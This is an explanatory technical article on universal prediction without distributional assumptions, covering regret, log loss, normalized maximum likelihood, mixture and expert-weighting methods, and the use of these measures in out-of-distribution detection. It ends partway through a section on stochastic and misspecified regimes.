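# Individual-sequence prediction without distributional assumptions and its use in out-of-distribution detection

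## Prediction when nothing is assumed about the source: setting and measures

Universal prediction, a branch of information theory and learning theory, studies how to forecast a sequence of outcomes without knowing how they arise. Classical statistics assumes a probability law, such as independent flips of a coin with some bias, and looks for the forecast with the smallest expected loss under that law. Universal prediction assumes no such law and looks for a single predictor that does nearly as well as the best member of a chosen set of models, whatever the data turn out to be. The theory goes back to the 1950s. More recently, researchers have also used its quantities for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognizing when an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data.

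### Why no absolute guarantee exists

Suppose a forecaster guesses the bits of a sequence one at a time and sees each bit after guessing it. For every deterministic rule the forecaster might follow, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. A hypothetical adversary who knows the rule can construct this sequence by working out each guess in advance and setting the bit to the opposite value.

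*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) compares the deterministic forecaster with two simple rivals, one that always guesses 0 and one that always guesses 1. On any sequence of n bits, at least one rival makes at most n/2 mistakes. The deterministic forecaster makes n mistakes on the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of its guess, so it makes at least n/2 more mistakes than the better rival. For example, a forecaster that guesses 0, 1, 0 on the sequence 1, 0, 1 makes three mistakes, while the rival that always guesses 1 makes one.

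Randomizing helps the forecaster a great deal. The forecaster chooses a probability and tosses a coin with that bias, and the adversary knows the bias but must fix the bit before the toss. Performance is now measured by expected mistakes. We can bound how far the forecaster must fall behind the better of the two constant rivals by averaging over all sequences of length n, which amounts to generating the bits with a fair coin. Every forecaster then expects n/2 mistakes. The better rival makes fewer than n/2 mistakes, by exactly the distance between the number of 1s and n/2, and that distance averages about 0.4√n. On some sequence, the forecaster must therefore fall at least that far behind. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the best randomized forecaster need not fall further behind than this. In *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998) show that for n = 100,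 some strategy makes at most 5 more expected mistakes than the better rival on every sequence, and every strategy makes at least 3 more on some sequence, whereas a deterministic rule can make 50 more.

This guarantee is still relative to rival predictors. A non-trivial absolute guarantee is impossible, even for a forecaster who announces probabilities instead of committing to a guess. At each step the adversary can choose a bit to which the forecaster gave probability one half or less, so the forecaster can be sure of giving every outcome at least one half only by announcing one half every time and ignoring the data. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, concludes that any non-trivial guarantee needs an assumption about either the mechanism that generates the data or the predictors used for comparison.

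### The hypothesis class and the individual setting

Universal prediction makes the second kind of assumption. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, explain why the set of competing predictors must be limited. For every sequence, there is a predictor that outputs exactly that sequence and has zero loss. If the comparison included all predictors, the best one in hindsight would always have zero loss, and the standard would again be perfection. The analyst therefore fixes a *hypothesis class*, a set of models, and compares the predictor with the best model in that set. The class might contain all constant predictors, all Markov predictors of a given order (which look only at the last few symbols), or all neural networks of a given size. Merhav and Feder call this set the "comparison class", and the online learning literature calls its members "experts".

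*Regret* is the predictor's total loss minus the total loss of the best model in the class. That model is chosen with the whole sequence known, whereas the predictor must forecast each symbol from the past alone. The predictor may use any rule, including one outside the class, but the reference must be a single model from the class, kept for the whole sequence.

In the *individual setting*, the training and test data are fixed values with no assumed probability distribution. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, compare it with two stochastic settings: the realizable setting, where a model in the class generated the data, and the misspecified setting, where the data come from a probability distribution that may lie outside the class. A regret bound in the individual setting holds for every sequence, so it also holds for sequences generated in either stochastic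 setting.

Individual-sequence prediction still makes an assumption, but about the class of predictors used for comparison. Merhav and Feder describe a duality in which the probabilistic theory restricts the data and leaves the predictors free, while the individual-sequence theory does the reverse. The choice of class can have a large effect on the result, and a forecaster can have low regret but make useless predictions if the class contains nothing better. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., a forecaster who tosses a fair coin has essentially no regret against constant predictors, because they are also wrong half the time. The same forecaster has high regret against first-order Markov predictors, because one of them predicts the opposite of the last bit and is almost never wrong.

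### Log loss, regret and ERM on three symbols

From here on the predictor assigns probabilities, and *log loss* measures it. If the predictor gave probability q to the symbol that occurred, it pays −ln q. The unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A symbol that received probability 1 costs nothing, one that received ½ costs 0.69 nats, and one that received 0 costs an infinite amount. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their log losses add, and the total loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the sequence as a whole. For a predictor q and models $p_\theta$, the regret on the sequence $y^n$ of n symbols is therefore

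$$R(q, y^n) = \ln \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(y^n)}{q(y^n)}.$$

Let the hypothesis class contain every constant model, where model θ gives probability θ to a 1 at each step. On the sequence 1, 1, 0, the best model in hindsight is θ = 2/3, which gives the sequence probability (2/3)(2/3)(1/3) = 4/27, a loss of 1.91 nats. One predictor always gives a 1 probability 1/2. Another follows Laplace's add-one rule, which makes each symbol's probability proportional to one plus its count so far. It gives the three symbols probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, so the sequence gets probability 1/12.

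| Sequence | Loss of best constant model | Loss of "always ½" | Regret of "always ½" | Loss of add-one rule | Regret of add-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 0.17 | 2.48 | 0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

All values are in nats. The add-one rule does worse than "always ½" on 1, 1, 0. The other six sequences of length three have the same values as one of these two rows, so the largest regret is 1.39 for the add-one rule and 2.08 for "always ½". A *minimax* predictor makes the largest regret as small as possible. For log loss, the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution achieves this minimum exactly.

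*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard method in machine learning, chooses the model with the smallest loss on the training set and then uses it on new data. With the training set 1, 1, 0, ERM chooses θ = 2/3, the same model that served as the reference above. The reference is evaluated only on data already seen, whereas ERM uses the model to predict the next symbol, with a loss of 0.41 nats if the symbol is a 1 and 1.10 if it is a 0. With the training set 1, 1, 1, ERM chooses θ = 1, which assigns probability 0 to a 0, so the loss is infinite if a 0 comes next. The add-one rule would give that 0 a probability of 1/5, for a loss of 1.61 nats. Under a stochastic assumption, one could argue that a 0 is unlikely after a long enough run of 1s, but in the individual setting a 0 can follow any run of 1s.

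Predicting that single next symbol is harder than predicting a long sequence, where a predictor can recover from early mistakes and regret averages over many steps. A trained classifier gets one test input, whose label may be anything, and Fogel and Feder point out that there is no agreed criterion for a good learner in this setting. The predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) learner is one proposal, and much of the work applying this theory to OOD detection builds on it.

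### Why log loss measures code length

A lossless code assigns each possible sequence a string of bits, its codeword, from which a decoder can recover the sequence. If no codeword is the beginning of another and the codeword for sequence y has ℓ(y) bits, the sum of $2^{-\ell(y)}$ over all sequences is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), which limits how many codewords can be short. The numbers $2^{-\ell(y)}$ therefore behave like probabilities, so every such code defines a predictor. Conversely, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns any sequential predictor into a code whose length on each sequence is very close to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to that sequence. Merhav and Feder call this negative logarithm the ideal code length.

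In the three-symbol example, the add-one rule needs 3.58 bits for 1, 1, 0 and 2 bits for 1, 1, 1. Writing either sequence down directly takes 3 bits, so the rule lengthens the first and shortens the second. Any code that shortens some sequences must lengthen others. The best constant model in hindsight would need 2.75 bits for 1, 1, 0. The gap of 0.83 bits is the regret from the table, converted to bits. Coding engineers call it redundancy, the extra bits needed because the best model isn't known in advance. *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1998) also equates regret with redundancy for constant models in general.

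The same arithmetic describes gambling, with lower log loss corresponding to higher final wealth. A bettor starts with 1 unit and, in each round, splits all the money between the two outcomes in proportion to the add-one probabilities, then gets back double the amount placed on the outcome that occurs. This leaves the bettor with 8/12, or about 0.67 units, after 1, 1, 0 and 2 units after 1, 1, 1.

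If a probability law generates the data, announcing the true conditional probabilities minimizes the expected log loss, so a forecaster who knows them gains nothing on average by announcing others. Log loss also allows a regret bound that does not grow with the length of the sequence. For a class of N models, Haussler and colleagues give a bound of ln N nats, whereas the worst-case regret for expected mistakes grows with the square root of the length. With 16 models, the log-loss bound is 2.8 nats for both 100 and 10,000 symbols, while the corresponding general bound on excess mistakes, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove in their 1998 paper, rises from 11.8 to about 118. The units differ, so only the growth of the two bounds can be compared. The drawback of log loss is that a single confident error can add an arbitrarily large loss.

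### Where the theory came from

The first prediction rules with guarantees for arbitrary sequences came from game theory. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits them to David Blackwell (1956) and James Hannan (1957). Hannan's method adds a little random noise to the accumulated loss of each available strategy, then plays the one with the smallest total. *A Conversation with James Hannan* notes that his strategies for repeated play are well suited to choosing the best forecaster. The work took decades to receive proper recognition. Cover's 1965 paper solved the case where a predictor is compared with two others that each always make the same prediction.

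Information theorists came to individual sequences through compression. Ziv and Lempel (1978), in *Compression of individual sequences via variable-rate coding*, defined the "compressibility" of an infinite sequence, without using a probability law, as the best compression ratio that any encoder with a finite number of internal states can approach on it. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, applied the idea to predicting bits. They showed that a predictor based on how the Lempel-Ziv algorithm divides a sequence into phrases attains, in the long run, the lowest error rate possible for any finite-state predictor. Merhav and Feder's 1998 survey brought together the game-theoretic and coding work and compared the stochastic and individual-sequence settings. Its formulations are still in use. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), for example, take their problem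 statement from it in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*.

### Out-of-distribution detection and its measures

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Here, a higher score always means a more unusual input. *In-distribution* inputs come from the same source as the training data, and OOD inputs come from a different one. Many quantities can serve as the score, including a classifier's lack of confidence, the number of bits a code needs for the input, or a regret. The theory of prediction can supply a score, but the threshold has to be chosen by other means.

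Suppose a test uses 20 in-distribution inputs, 19 with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19, and one with a score of 40. It also uses five OOD inputs, with scores of 12.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 50. If the detector flags every score above a threshold of 20, it flags one of the 20 in-distribution inputs, so its *false-alarm rate* is 5%. It also catches three of the five OOD inputs, or 60%. Papers report this 60% as *TNR at 95% TPR*, the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The name is confusing because "positive" here means in-distribution. The TPR is the share of in-distribution inputs that pass, and the TNR is the share of OOD inputs caught. Some papers instead report the share of OOD inputs missed, here 40%, as "FPR at 95% TPR".

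*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. The example has 5 × 20 = 100 such pairs. The OOD input at 12.5 scores higher than 12 of the in-distribution inputs, the one at 18.5 higher than 18, those at 25 and 30 higher than 19 each, and the one at 50 higher than all 20. The total is 88 pairs out of 100, so the AUROC is 88%, compared with 50% for chance. A detector with this AUROC can still miss two OOD inputs in five at an ordinary threshold. For anyone who plans to act on the flags, that miss rate matters more than the AUROC.

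Setting the threshold required only in-distribution scores, but the AUROC and the catch rate depend on which OOD inputs the tester picked. A detector that separates photographs of familiar animals from photographs of street signs may do much worse at separating them from photographs of unfamiliar animals. The 5% false-alarm rate will hold for new inputs only if they resemble the 20 used to set the threshold, which is an assumption about their source.

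Out-of-distribution detection fits awkwardly with individual-sequence prediction, because "out of distribution" compares two sources and the individual setting has none. Regret needs no source, since it compares two predictors on the same data. But a regret bound that holds for every sequence holds equally for familiar and unfamiliar data, so the bound cannot be used alone to distinguish them. If the regret of a particular input can be used to do so, it must be because of how regret varies across inputs. The question is whether a prediction guarantee that needs no model of the source also yields a detector that needs none.

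## Building a predictor for a sequence

An analyst building a universal predictor first chooses a loss, because it determines how fast regret grows and whether the predictor has to randomize. The analyst then chooses a hypothesis class, asks whether the length of the sequence will be known in advance, and picks a method for combining the models in the class.

### Choosing the loss

Log loss is the natural choice when someone will use the probabilities themselves, for example to compress data or to measure how surprising an outcome was. Squared error suits numerical forecasts. When forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the general formula of Haussler and colleagues bounds the regret against M models by ½ ln M, which is half the log-loss bound and also does not depend on the sequence's length. Vanli and Kozat (2013) prove in *A Unified Approach to Universal Prediction* that randomizing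 cannot lower the worst-case regret under squared error.

Counting mistakes suits decisions where every error costs the same, provided the analyst accepts randomization and the faster growth of regret.

Probabilities that do well under log loss can still give bad guesses when the predictor always picks the more probable symbol. One example is the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) rule, which makes each symbol's probability proportional to its count so far plus one half. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., its log-loss regret against constant models is only 3.65 bits after 100 symbols. But before every 0 the counts are tied, so the guess is a coin toss, and before every 1 there has been one more 0 than 1, so the guess is 0 and is wrong. As Feder and colleagues point out, majority guessing is wrong 75% of the time on this sequence, while either constant guess is wrong only half the time.

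Lomnitz and Feder (2013), in *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences*, fix this by adding random noise to the counts before converting them to probabilities. A forecaster who acts on the noisy probabilities has vanishing regret per symbol under log loss and under every bounded loss. When the loss is known, though, it is better to use a method built for that loss, because the general method's guarantee is weaker. For 100 binary guesses, its bound allows 80 more expected mistakes than the best constant guess, whereas the bound for a method built for counting mistakes allows 5.9.

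### Choosing the class, and whether the length is known

A larger class contains a model with lower loss in hindsight, but it also increases the regret. The predictor's loss is at most the sum of that model's loss and the regret, so a larger class is worth using only if it lowers the best model's loss by more than it raises the regret.

A binary Markov model of order k has a separate probability for each of the $2^k$ possible contexts (the last k bits). A predictor can compete with all such models by running a separate KT rule in each context. The KT rule has a regret of at most ½ log₂ m + 1 bits on m symbols, so on 1,000 bits the total regret is at most 6 bits at order 0, 111 bits at order 5 and 508 bits at order 8. Going from order 5 to order 8 adds about 400 bits to the bound, and on most short sequences the better fit saves fewer bits than that.

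If the sequence length is known, the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution gives the smallest worst-case regret under log loss. A mixture with fixed prior weights can be used without knowing the length. Methods for bounded losses have a tuning constant that depends on the length, but if the length is unknown, the forecaster can start with a guess of 1 and restart with double the guess each time the sequence exceeds it. The total regret bound over all restarts is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known length.

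### Mixing a finite class under log loss

Suppose the class has models $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and the analyst gives model j a prior weight $w_j$, with the weights adding to 1. The mixture predictor gives a sequence $y^n$ the probability

$$q(y^n) = \sum_{j} w_j\, p_j(y^n).$$

Every term of the sum is non-negative, so $q(y^n) \ge w_j\,p_j(y^n)$ for each j. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

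$$-\ln q(y^n) \le -\ln p_j(y^n) + \ln \frac{1}{w_j}.$$

The mixture's log loss therefore exceeds model j's by at most $\ln(1/w_j)$ nats, on every sequence and at every length. With equal weights, the bound is ln M. The proof requires no assumptions about the data. The prior weights only set how much regret the analyst will tolerate against each model, and need not express anyone's beliefs. The bound is 1 bit for a model with weight ½ and about 10 bits for one with weight 1/1,000, and there is no bound for a model with weight 0.

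To use the mixture one symbol at a time, the forecaster keeps a weight for each model, proportional to the model's prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data so far. The forecast for the next symbol is the weighted average of the models' forecasts. After each symbol, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule, used here only as a calculation, multiplying each weight by the probability that model assigned to the symbol and then rescaling the weights to sum to one.

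A different method, the two-part code, first encodes which model fits the data best, then encodes the data using that model. With equal prior weights, its regret is exactly ln M on every sequence. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that the mixture is never worse and strictly better whenever more than one model gives the sequence positive probability. The two-part code also can't produce forecasts as the data arrive, because the best model is known only at the end.

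Mixtures also help when the analyst doesn't know which model class to use. Merhav and Feder describe a two-stage mixture, which mixes the models within each class and then mixes the classes. For Markov models, order k can be given weight 1/((k+1)(k+2)), since these weights sum to 1 over all orders. If order 5 turns out best, not knowing the order adds log₂ 42, or 5.4 bits, of regret, which is small next to the 111 bits for learning the 32 probabilities of an order-5 model.

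### The NML distribution and why it is minimax

The ln M bound can be far too high when the models resemble each other. To find the best possible worst case, consider first what an ideal predictor would do. It would give each sequence the highest probability that any model in the class gives it. These maximum probabilities add up to more than 1 as soon as the class contains two different models, so they are not a probability distribution. Their total is the Shtarkov sum,

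$$S_n = \sum_{y^n} \max_\theta\, p_\theta(y^n),$$

and dividing by it gives the NML distribution,

$$q_{\mathrm{NML}}(y^n) = \frac{\max_\theta\, p_\theta(y^n)}{S_n}.$$

The regret of NML on a sequence $y^n$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the maximum probability to $q_{\mathrm{NML}}(y^n)$. Since $q_{\mathrm{NML}}(y^n)$ is the maximum probability divided by $S_n$, the regret is $\ln S_n$ on every sequence.

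This equality proves that NML is minimax. Let q be any other distribution over sequences of length n. Both distributions add up to 1, so q must give some sequence z less probability than NML does. On z, the regret of q is larger than ln $S_n$, so its worst case is larger too. NML is thus the only minimax predictor, and the minimax regret is the logarithm of the Shtarkov sum. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2022), in *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors*, give an exact version for any predictor q:

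$$\max_{y^n} R(q, y^n) = \ln S_n + \max_{y^n} \ln \frac{q_{\mathrm{NML}}(y^n)}{q(y^n)}.$$

The second term is the price of using q in place of NML, and it depends only on the sequence that q underrates most.

NML's regret can be well below the general bound. One example is a class of nine coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For four tosses the Shtarkov sum is 2.51, so the minimax regret is 1.33 bits, compared with the general bound of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Four tosses are too few to distinguish a coin with probability 0.2 from one with 0.3, so the class behaves as if it had about two and a half members. For long sequences the Shtarkov sum approaches 9.

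NML is easiest to justify when the analyst has no reason to favour any model over the others. *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes that the complexity term depends only on which distributions the class contains, and requires no choice of prior or parameterization. A mixture is better when the analyst has reasons to favour some models, or when the Shtarkov sum is too hard to compute.

### A worked example with four binary outcomes

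Let the class contain every constant model, with any probability θ of a 1 between 0 and 1. There are 16 sequences of length four. The two constant ones, 0000 and 1111, have a maximum probability of 1. For the eight sequences with a single odd symbol, such as 0001, the best model gives (1/4)(3/4)³ = 27/256. For the six balanced sequences, such as 0011, it gives 1/16. The Shtarkov sum is

$$2 \times 1 + 8 \times \tfrac{27}{256} + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 3.21875,$$

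and its base-2 logarithm is 1.687, the regret of NML in bits on all 16 sequences.

The KT rule gives 0000 the probability ½ · ¾ · ⅚ · ⅞ = 35/128. It gives 0001 a probability of 5/128 and 0011 a probability of 3/128, and reordering the symbols in either sequence doesn't change its probability. The add-one rule gives the same three sequences probabilities of 1/5, 1/20 and 1/30.

| Sequence | Number of this kind | NML regret | KT regret | Add-one regret |
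|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 2 | 1.687 | 1.871 | 2.322 |
| 0001 | 8 | 1.687 | 1.433 | 1.077 |
| 0011 | 6 | 1.687 | 1.415 | 0.907 |

The KT rule's regret is 0.18 bits higher than NML's on the two constant sequences and lower on the other fourteen. Both KT and the add-one rule are mixtures over all values of θ. The add-one rule weights them uniformly, whereas KT uses Jeffreys' prior, $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, so KT does better when one symbol never appears. The difference grows with length. On 1,000 identical symbols, the add-one rule has a regret of 10.0 bits and KT has 5.8 bits, while the minimax value is 5.3 bits.

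Bondaschi and Gastpar also propose a family of predictors between KT and NML. One of them makes the probability of a symbol with count m proportional to $\sqrt{(m+\frac14)(m+\frac34)}$. Applied symbol by symbol to the four-outcome example, it has a worst-case regret of 1.77 bits, a little over halfway from KT to NML, and it is as easy to compute as KT. The improvement over KT is about a tenth of a bit, which won't matter for most purposes, so KT is the sensible default for constant models.

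### How regret grows with the number of parameters

The ln M bound gives no guarantee for a continuous class, because M is infinite and each single model has weight zero in a mixture. Haussler and colleagues explain informally why a term of about (k/2) ln n replaces ln M when the class has k parameters and there are n observations. Parameter values closer together than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ give nearly the same fit. A grid with that spacing has about $\sqrt{n}$ points per parameter, or $n^{k/2}$ in total, and the logarithm of this number is (k/2) ln n.

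Jorma Rissanen's asymptotic formula for the Shtarkov sum supplies the constant:

$$\ln S_n = \frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \ln\int \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta + o(1),$$

where the last term vanishes as n grows. $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from θ. The integral is large when the class contains many models that data can tell apart. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) and *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) treat versions of NML for outcomes that arrive with inputs, and average-case regret, where a model in the class generates the data, grows at the same (k/2) ln n rate for smooth classes.

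For a binary constant model, $I(\theta) = 1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ and the integral equals π, so the formula gives ½ ln(πn/2). At n = 4 this is 1.33 bits, well below the exact value of 1.69, but at n = 100 it is 3.65 bits, close to the exact 3.72. A published value of the constant is worth checking on a small case, because the worked example in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* mistakenly uses the reciprocal of the Fisher information. Its constant would make the minimax regret at n = 4 about −1.7 bits, but minimax regret can't be negative because the Shtarkov sum is never below 1.

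The formula holds only if the integral is finite, the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edge of their range, and the class behaves like an exponential family, a group that includes Gaussian, Poisson and multinomial models. According to the same tutorial, the approximation also generally requires k to be much smaller than n. For binary data, a predictor that always assigns probability ½ to each outcome has a regret of at most n bits, so the minimax regret can't be higher than that. With 1,000 parameters and 1,000 observations, the limit is 1,000 bits, but the term (k/2) log₂ n alone comes to almost 5,000 bits, so it can't be an estimate of the minimax regret. Modern neural networks are usually far outside the range where the formula applies.

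### Weighting experts when the loss is bounded

The standard method for mistakes, or any loss between 0 and 1, is exponential weighting. The forecaster has a learning rate η > 0 and M experts, each of which gives advice in every round.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where ℓ is the loss of that expert's advice in this round.

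As before, an adversary may know the weights but must fix the outcome before the draw.

The proof of the bound follows the total weight, which starts at M. Let $\hat L$ be the forecaster's total expected loss over n rounds and $L^*$ the total loss of the best expert. In a round where the forecaster's expected loss is $\bar\ell$, the total weight is multiplied by the average of $e^{-\eta\ell}$ over the draw. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that this average is at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell + \eta^2/8}$. After n rounds the total weight is therefore at most $M e^{-\eta \hat L + n\eta^2/8}$. It is also at least the weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

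$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln M}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}.$$

If η is small, the forecaster shifts weight away from bad experts slowly, and if η is large, it shifts weight too much in response to recent losses. The best value, $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln M / n}$, makes the two terms of the bound equal and gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln M}$.

With two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", and n = 100, the learning rate is 0.235 and the bound is 5.9 mistakes. Suppose the first ten bits contain seven 1s. The "always 1" expert has made three mistakes and the "always 0" expert seven, so "always 1" has $e^{4 \times 0.235}$, or about 2.6, times the weight of "always 0". The forecaster therefore guesses 1 with probability 0.72. Majority guessing would guess 1 with certainty, and this certainty is why the alternating sequence defeats it.

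If the loss is convex in the forecast, as squared error is, the forecaster can announce the weighted average of the experts' forecasts instead of drawing one at random, and the bound is the same or better. Log loss is unbounded, so the proof above doesn't cover it, but the method still applies. With η = 1, the factor $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability the expert gave to the outcome, and exponential weighting becomes the Bayesian mixture. Merhav and Feder explain why the √n term then disappears. Under log loss and squared error, there is always a single forecast whose $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is at least the weighted average of the experts' values, so no $\eta^2/8$ penalty builds up from round to round. No such forecast exists when the loss counts mistakes.

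The bound can be loose in practice because it takes the worst case over sets of experts as well as over sequences. A thousand nearly identical experts get the same bound as a thousand very different ones, although the true regret against the nearly identical ones is close to zero. The forecaster also has to run all M experts in parallel, which is infeasible for most very large classes unless their structure allows a faster computation.

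### Predictors with memory

A finite-state predictor has one of S internal states, makes a fixed guess in each state, and moves to a new state after each bit by a fixed rule. This class includes every predictor with bounded memory, such as Markov predictors. Feder and colleagues designed a predictor to do nearly as well as the best of them, starting with the one-state case. For that case, their predictor estimates the share of each symbol by the add-one rule and guesses the more frequent symbol if its share is clearly above one half. If the share is close to one half, it guesses at random, with a probability that changes gradually with the share. The range of shares that leads to a random guess narrows as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after t bits. Over n bits, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best constant guess by at most $\sqrt{n+1} + \tfrac12$, or 10.5 for 100 bits. This bound is worse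 than the 5.9 of exponential weighting, but the rule can be used without knowing the sequence's length.

For a machine with a known update rule, the forecaster keeps separate counts in each state. But the best update rule depends on the sequence. There are $S^{2S}$ possible rules, or 65,536 for four states, and tracking them all is impractical for larger S. Feder and colleagues avoided this by using Markov predictors. On any sequence, the best Markov predictor of order k has an error rate at most $\sqrt{\ln S / (2(k+1))}$ above that of the best S-state machine. A Markov predictor whose order grows slowly enough, no faster than the logarithm of the sequence length, therefore does at least as well as every finite-state machine in the limit. Merhav and Feder (1993), in *Universal Schemes for Sequential Decision from Individual Data Sequences*, study finite-state schemes for a wider family of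 additive losses.

The guarantee can require a very long sequence before it becomes useful. Against four-state machines, the guarantee at order 10 allows an error rate 25 percentage points higher than theirs, and reducing that gap to one point would require an order of almost 7,000. These are worst-case figures, and the predictor may do far better on real sequences, but the theorem gives no useful bound at practical lengths.

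The Lempel-Ziv predictor increases the order automatically. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that hasn't yet appeared as a phrase. For example, it cuts 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. The predictor uses the part of the current phrase seen so far as its context and keeps counts for each context. Phrases get longer as the sequence goes on, so the contexts do too. The method is simple, but the bound on its excess error rate falls only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from a thousand symbols to a trillion would only halve the bound.

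Feder and colleagues also compared how well finite-state machines can compress a sequence with how well they can predict it. They found that a sequence's compressibility limits the range of its lowest possible error rate but does not determine it. For example, a sequence that compresses to half a bit per symbol can have a lowest error rate anywhere between 11% and 25%.

Context-tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced in 1995, is usually the better choice under log loss. It mixes over Markov models in which the length of the context can vary. Perhaps only the last bit matters after a 1, but the last two matter after a 0. Such a model is a tree whose leaves are its contexts. The analyst sets a maximum depth D and gives each context s a weighted probability $P_w(s)$ for the bits that followed it. At depth D, this is the KT probability of those bits. At smaller depths,

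$$P_w(s) = \tfrac12 P_{\mathrm{KT}}(s) + \tfrac12 P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s),$$

where 0s and 1s are the contexts that extend s by one bit further into the past. The first term treats all the bits after s alike, and the second splits them by one more past bit. The value for the empty context is the probability of the whole sequence.

Multiplying out the recursion shows that this value is a mixture over every tree of depth at most D, so the mixture bound applies. At depth 5 there are 458,330 trees, yet each new bit changes the values of only six contexts. A binary tree with S leaves has 2S − 1 nodes, each contributing at most one factor of ½, so not knowing the tree adds at most 2S − 1 bits of regret. The KT rules in the leaves add at most (S/2) log₂(n/S) + S bits. For the three-context model above and 1,000 bits, the total bound is 20.6 bits, compared with 111 for a full order-5 model. If the sequence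 needs all 32 contexts, not knowing this in advance adds little regret.

### How these constructions fail

A class that is too rich gives no useful guarantee. Suppose it contains a perfect model for every binary sequence of length n, as the class of all Markov chains of order n − 1 does if the starting bits can also be chosen freely. Each of the $2^n$ sequences then has a maximum probability of 1, so the Shtarkov sum is $2^n$ and the minimax regret is n bits. NML gives every sequence the same probability and so predicts ½ at every step. It is still minimax, but its forecasts don't depend on past bits. Regret that grows in proportion to the sequence length is a sign that the class is too rich. An analyst who can't compute the regret can instead fit the class to random bits. If it fits them almost perfectly, it has no useful worst-case guarantee at that length.

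With continuous outcomes, the Shtarkov sum becomes an integral and may be infinite. This happens with a single observation x and the class of all Gaussian distributions with variance 1. Whatever x is, the best model has its mean at x and gives x a density of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The integral of this constant over the real line is infinite, so NML doesn't exist. No other predictor has finite worst-case regret either, because its density would have to be above some positive constant everywhere, and no probability density has that property.

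The usual remedy is to restrict the parameters. If the mean must lie between −A and A, the integral for one observation is $1 + 2A/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the minimax regret is 2.2 nats for A = 10 and 6.7 nats for A = 1,000. The regret therefore depends on the analyst's choice of range, and the guarantee is void if the analyst chooses it after seeing the data. A prior on the parameters is a less restrictive remedy, but the regret then grows without limit as the data move away from where the prior is concentrated. In both cases, a reported regret means little without the range or prior used to compute it.

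NML also fails as a sequential forecaster when the sequence length is unknown. With constant binary models, its probability for a second 0 after a first 0 is 0.800 if the sequence has two symbols, 0.795 if it has three and 0.791 if it has four. This probability approaches the KT value of 0.75 as the length grows. The differences are small, but an analyst who picks the wrong length loses the equal-regret property, and one who keeps changing the length is no longer using a single distribution over sequences. NML is also hard to compute, because the Shtarkov sum has $2^n$ terms for binary data. For constant models, grouping sequences by their number of 1s reduces this to n + 1 terms. Most model classes don't allow such grouping, so the analyst must approximate the sum, and the minimax guarantee then holds only up to the approximation error.

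## Reading a regret bound under statistical, stochastic and adversarial data

The minimax regret bound ln $S_n$ holds for every sequence. Many published regret bounds are weaker because they average over random data or assume that a model in the class produced the data. Before relying on a bound, a reader needs to know which data sources the theorem covers and which reference the predictor is compared with.

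### Four regimes

Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, treat all the cases as one game. The analyst chooses a predictor q. An opponent then chooses a source P from a set Φ of allowed sources, and a model θ from the hypothesis class to serve as the comparator. The value of the game is

$$F_n(\Phi) = \min_q \max_{P \in \Phi} \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y^n \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{p_\theta(y^n)}{q(y^n)}\right],$$

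where the expectation averages over the sequences that P generates. The regimes differ only in Φ:

- In the stochastic regime, Φ contains only the models in the class. The source is then its own best comparator, and the value is $C_n = \min_q \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{y^n \sim p_\theta}[\ln p_\theta(y^n)/q(y^n)]$.
- In the misspecified regime, Φ is some other set of random sources, which need not belong to the class. The value $F_n(\Phi)$ depends on the set.
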